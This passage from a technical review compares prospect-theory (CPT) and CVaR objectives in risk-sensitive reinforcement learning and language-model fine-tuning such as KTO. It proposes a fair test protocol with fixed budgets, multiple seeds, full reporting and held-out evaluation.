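Two more recent multi-agent methods apply CPT at each step, as nested CPT does. A method in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) applies CPT to possible next-step values and trains policies for a range of CPT parameters, so that the policies can represent different people without human data. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) estimates payoffs by Q-learning and has the agent choose the action with the highest prospect value.

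The critic's resolution matters for both objectives. Luo and Delage predict a fixed number of quantiles at evenly spaced levels. With 20 quantiles, only the one at 2.5% lies inside a 5% tail, and an event with probability 0.001 does not appear. Quantiles that are predicted separately can also cross, so that the predicted 10% quantile is lower than the predicted 5% quantile. They prevent this by predicting the lowest quantile and then a series of positive increments.

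### The missing comparison

None of these studies trains one agent on the static CPT value and another on static CVaR in the same task. The Atari experiments come closest, but their agents use only CPT's probability weights and choose actions greedily at each step. The Safety Gym experiments also use CPT's utilities, but they compare CPT with Wang's distortion function instead of CVaR.

The existing results cannot fill this gap because their tasks differ too much. The 2025 and 2026 tests of static CVaR use tasks such as mazes and simulated landings, where cautious behaviour is easy to recognise. The 2022 Safety Gym runs for CPT did not show that CPT training improves even the CPT value.

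### Fine-tuning language models

*Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* (Ethayarajh et al., 2024), which Lepel and Barakat cite, introduced Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method for fine-tuning language models on answers that people have labelled as desirable or undesirable. KTO defines an answer's implied reward as the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the fine-tuned model and its probability under the original model. The reference point is the average implied reward of the fine-tuned model's own answers.

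KTO then passes the difference between the implied reward and the reference point through an S-shaped curve, with separate multipliers for desirable and undesirable answers. Training makes desirable answers more likely and undesirable ones less likely, and the effect diminishes far from the reference point. KTO borrows the utility function from prospect theory but not the weight functions. A rare bad answer therefore counts in proportion to its frequency, so KTO does not optimise the CPT value.

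Some other methods train on the answers with the lowest rewards, which is closer to CVaR. The designer has to choose whether to take this tail over the whole batch or separately for each prompt, and the two choices give different objectives even with the same reward and α. A tail taken over the whole batch may consist mainly of answers to a few difficult prompts, in which case training concentrates on those prompts. With a separate tail for each prompt, training targets the model's worst answers to each one.

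### A test protocol

A fair comparison requires training agents on both objectives in the same tasks, with the same network and inputs, including accumulated reward. The designer fixes α, the reference point, the utilities and the weight functions before training. Two further agents make the results easier to interpret. One maximises mean return, and the other maximises expected utility without probability weights, which helps separate the effects of utility and weighting.

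At least one task should have a known best policy for each objective. In the two-armed example, the CPT agent should gamble about 26% of the time and the CVaR agent should never gamble. In the larger tasks, caution should lower the average return and be easy to recognise. Luo and Delage left out two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, because agents could earn high returns while wandering near the start, which made it unclear what cautious behaviour would look like.

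Every method gets the same number of environment steps, not the same number of updates. These steps include any preliminary training, such as training the risk-neutral policy for return capping in Lunar Lander. Each method also gets the same number of trials to tune its settings.

The designer repeats training with at least ten random seeds and reports every run. In the road-network task, Mead and colleagues left two failed CVaR-PPO runs out of the main plot and showed the complete results in an appendix. This makes the typical successful run easier to see in the main plot but hides a one-in-four chance of failure, which matters to anyone choosing a method for its safety.

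The designer chooses the final version of each policy using one set of episodes and scores it on another. Using the same episodes for both tends to make the scores too high, especially for CVaR, whose estimate is already biased upward. The test should run the policy exactly as the designer will deploy it, with or without random actions.

If a policy is tested on 1,000 episodes, only 50 fall in the 5% tail. For normally distributed returns, the standard error of CVaR is then about 8% of the standard deviation of the return, and 10,000 episodes reduce it to about 2.5%. These figures describe the uncertainty about one trained policy. To compare training methods, the designer can use a bootstrap that resamples the training runs and then the episodes within each run. The designer should also simulate any known rare disaster that is missing from the test.

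The designer computes each policy's CPT value, CVaR and mean return from the same test episodes. The agents trained on an objective should score highest on it. If the CVaR agents have a higher CPT value than the CPT agents, and the interval for the difference excludes zero, CPT training has failed to find a better policy that the same network can represent. The designer should then fix the training before concluding which objective produces better behaviour.
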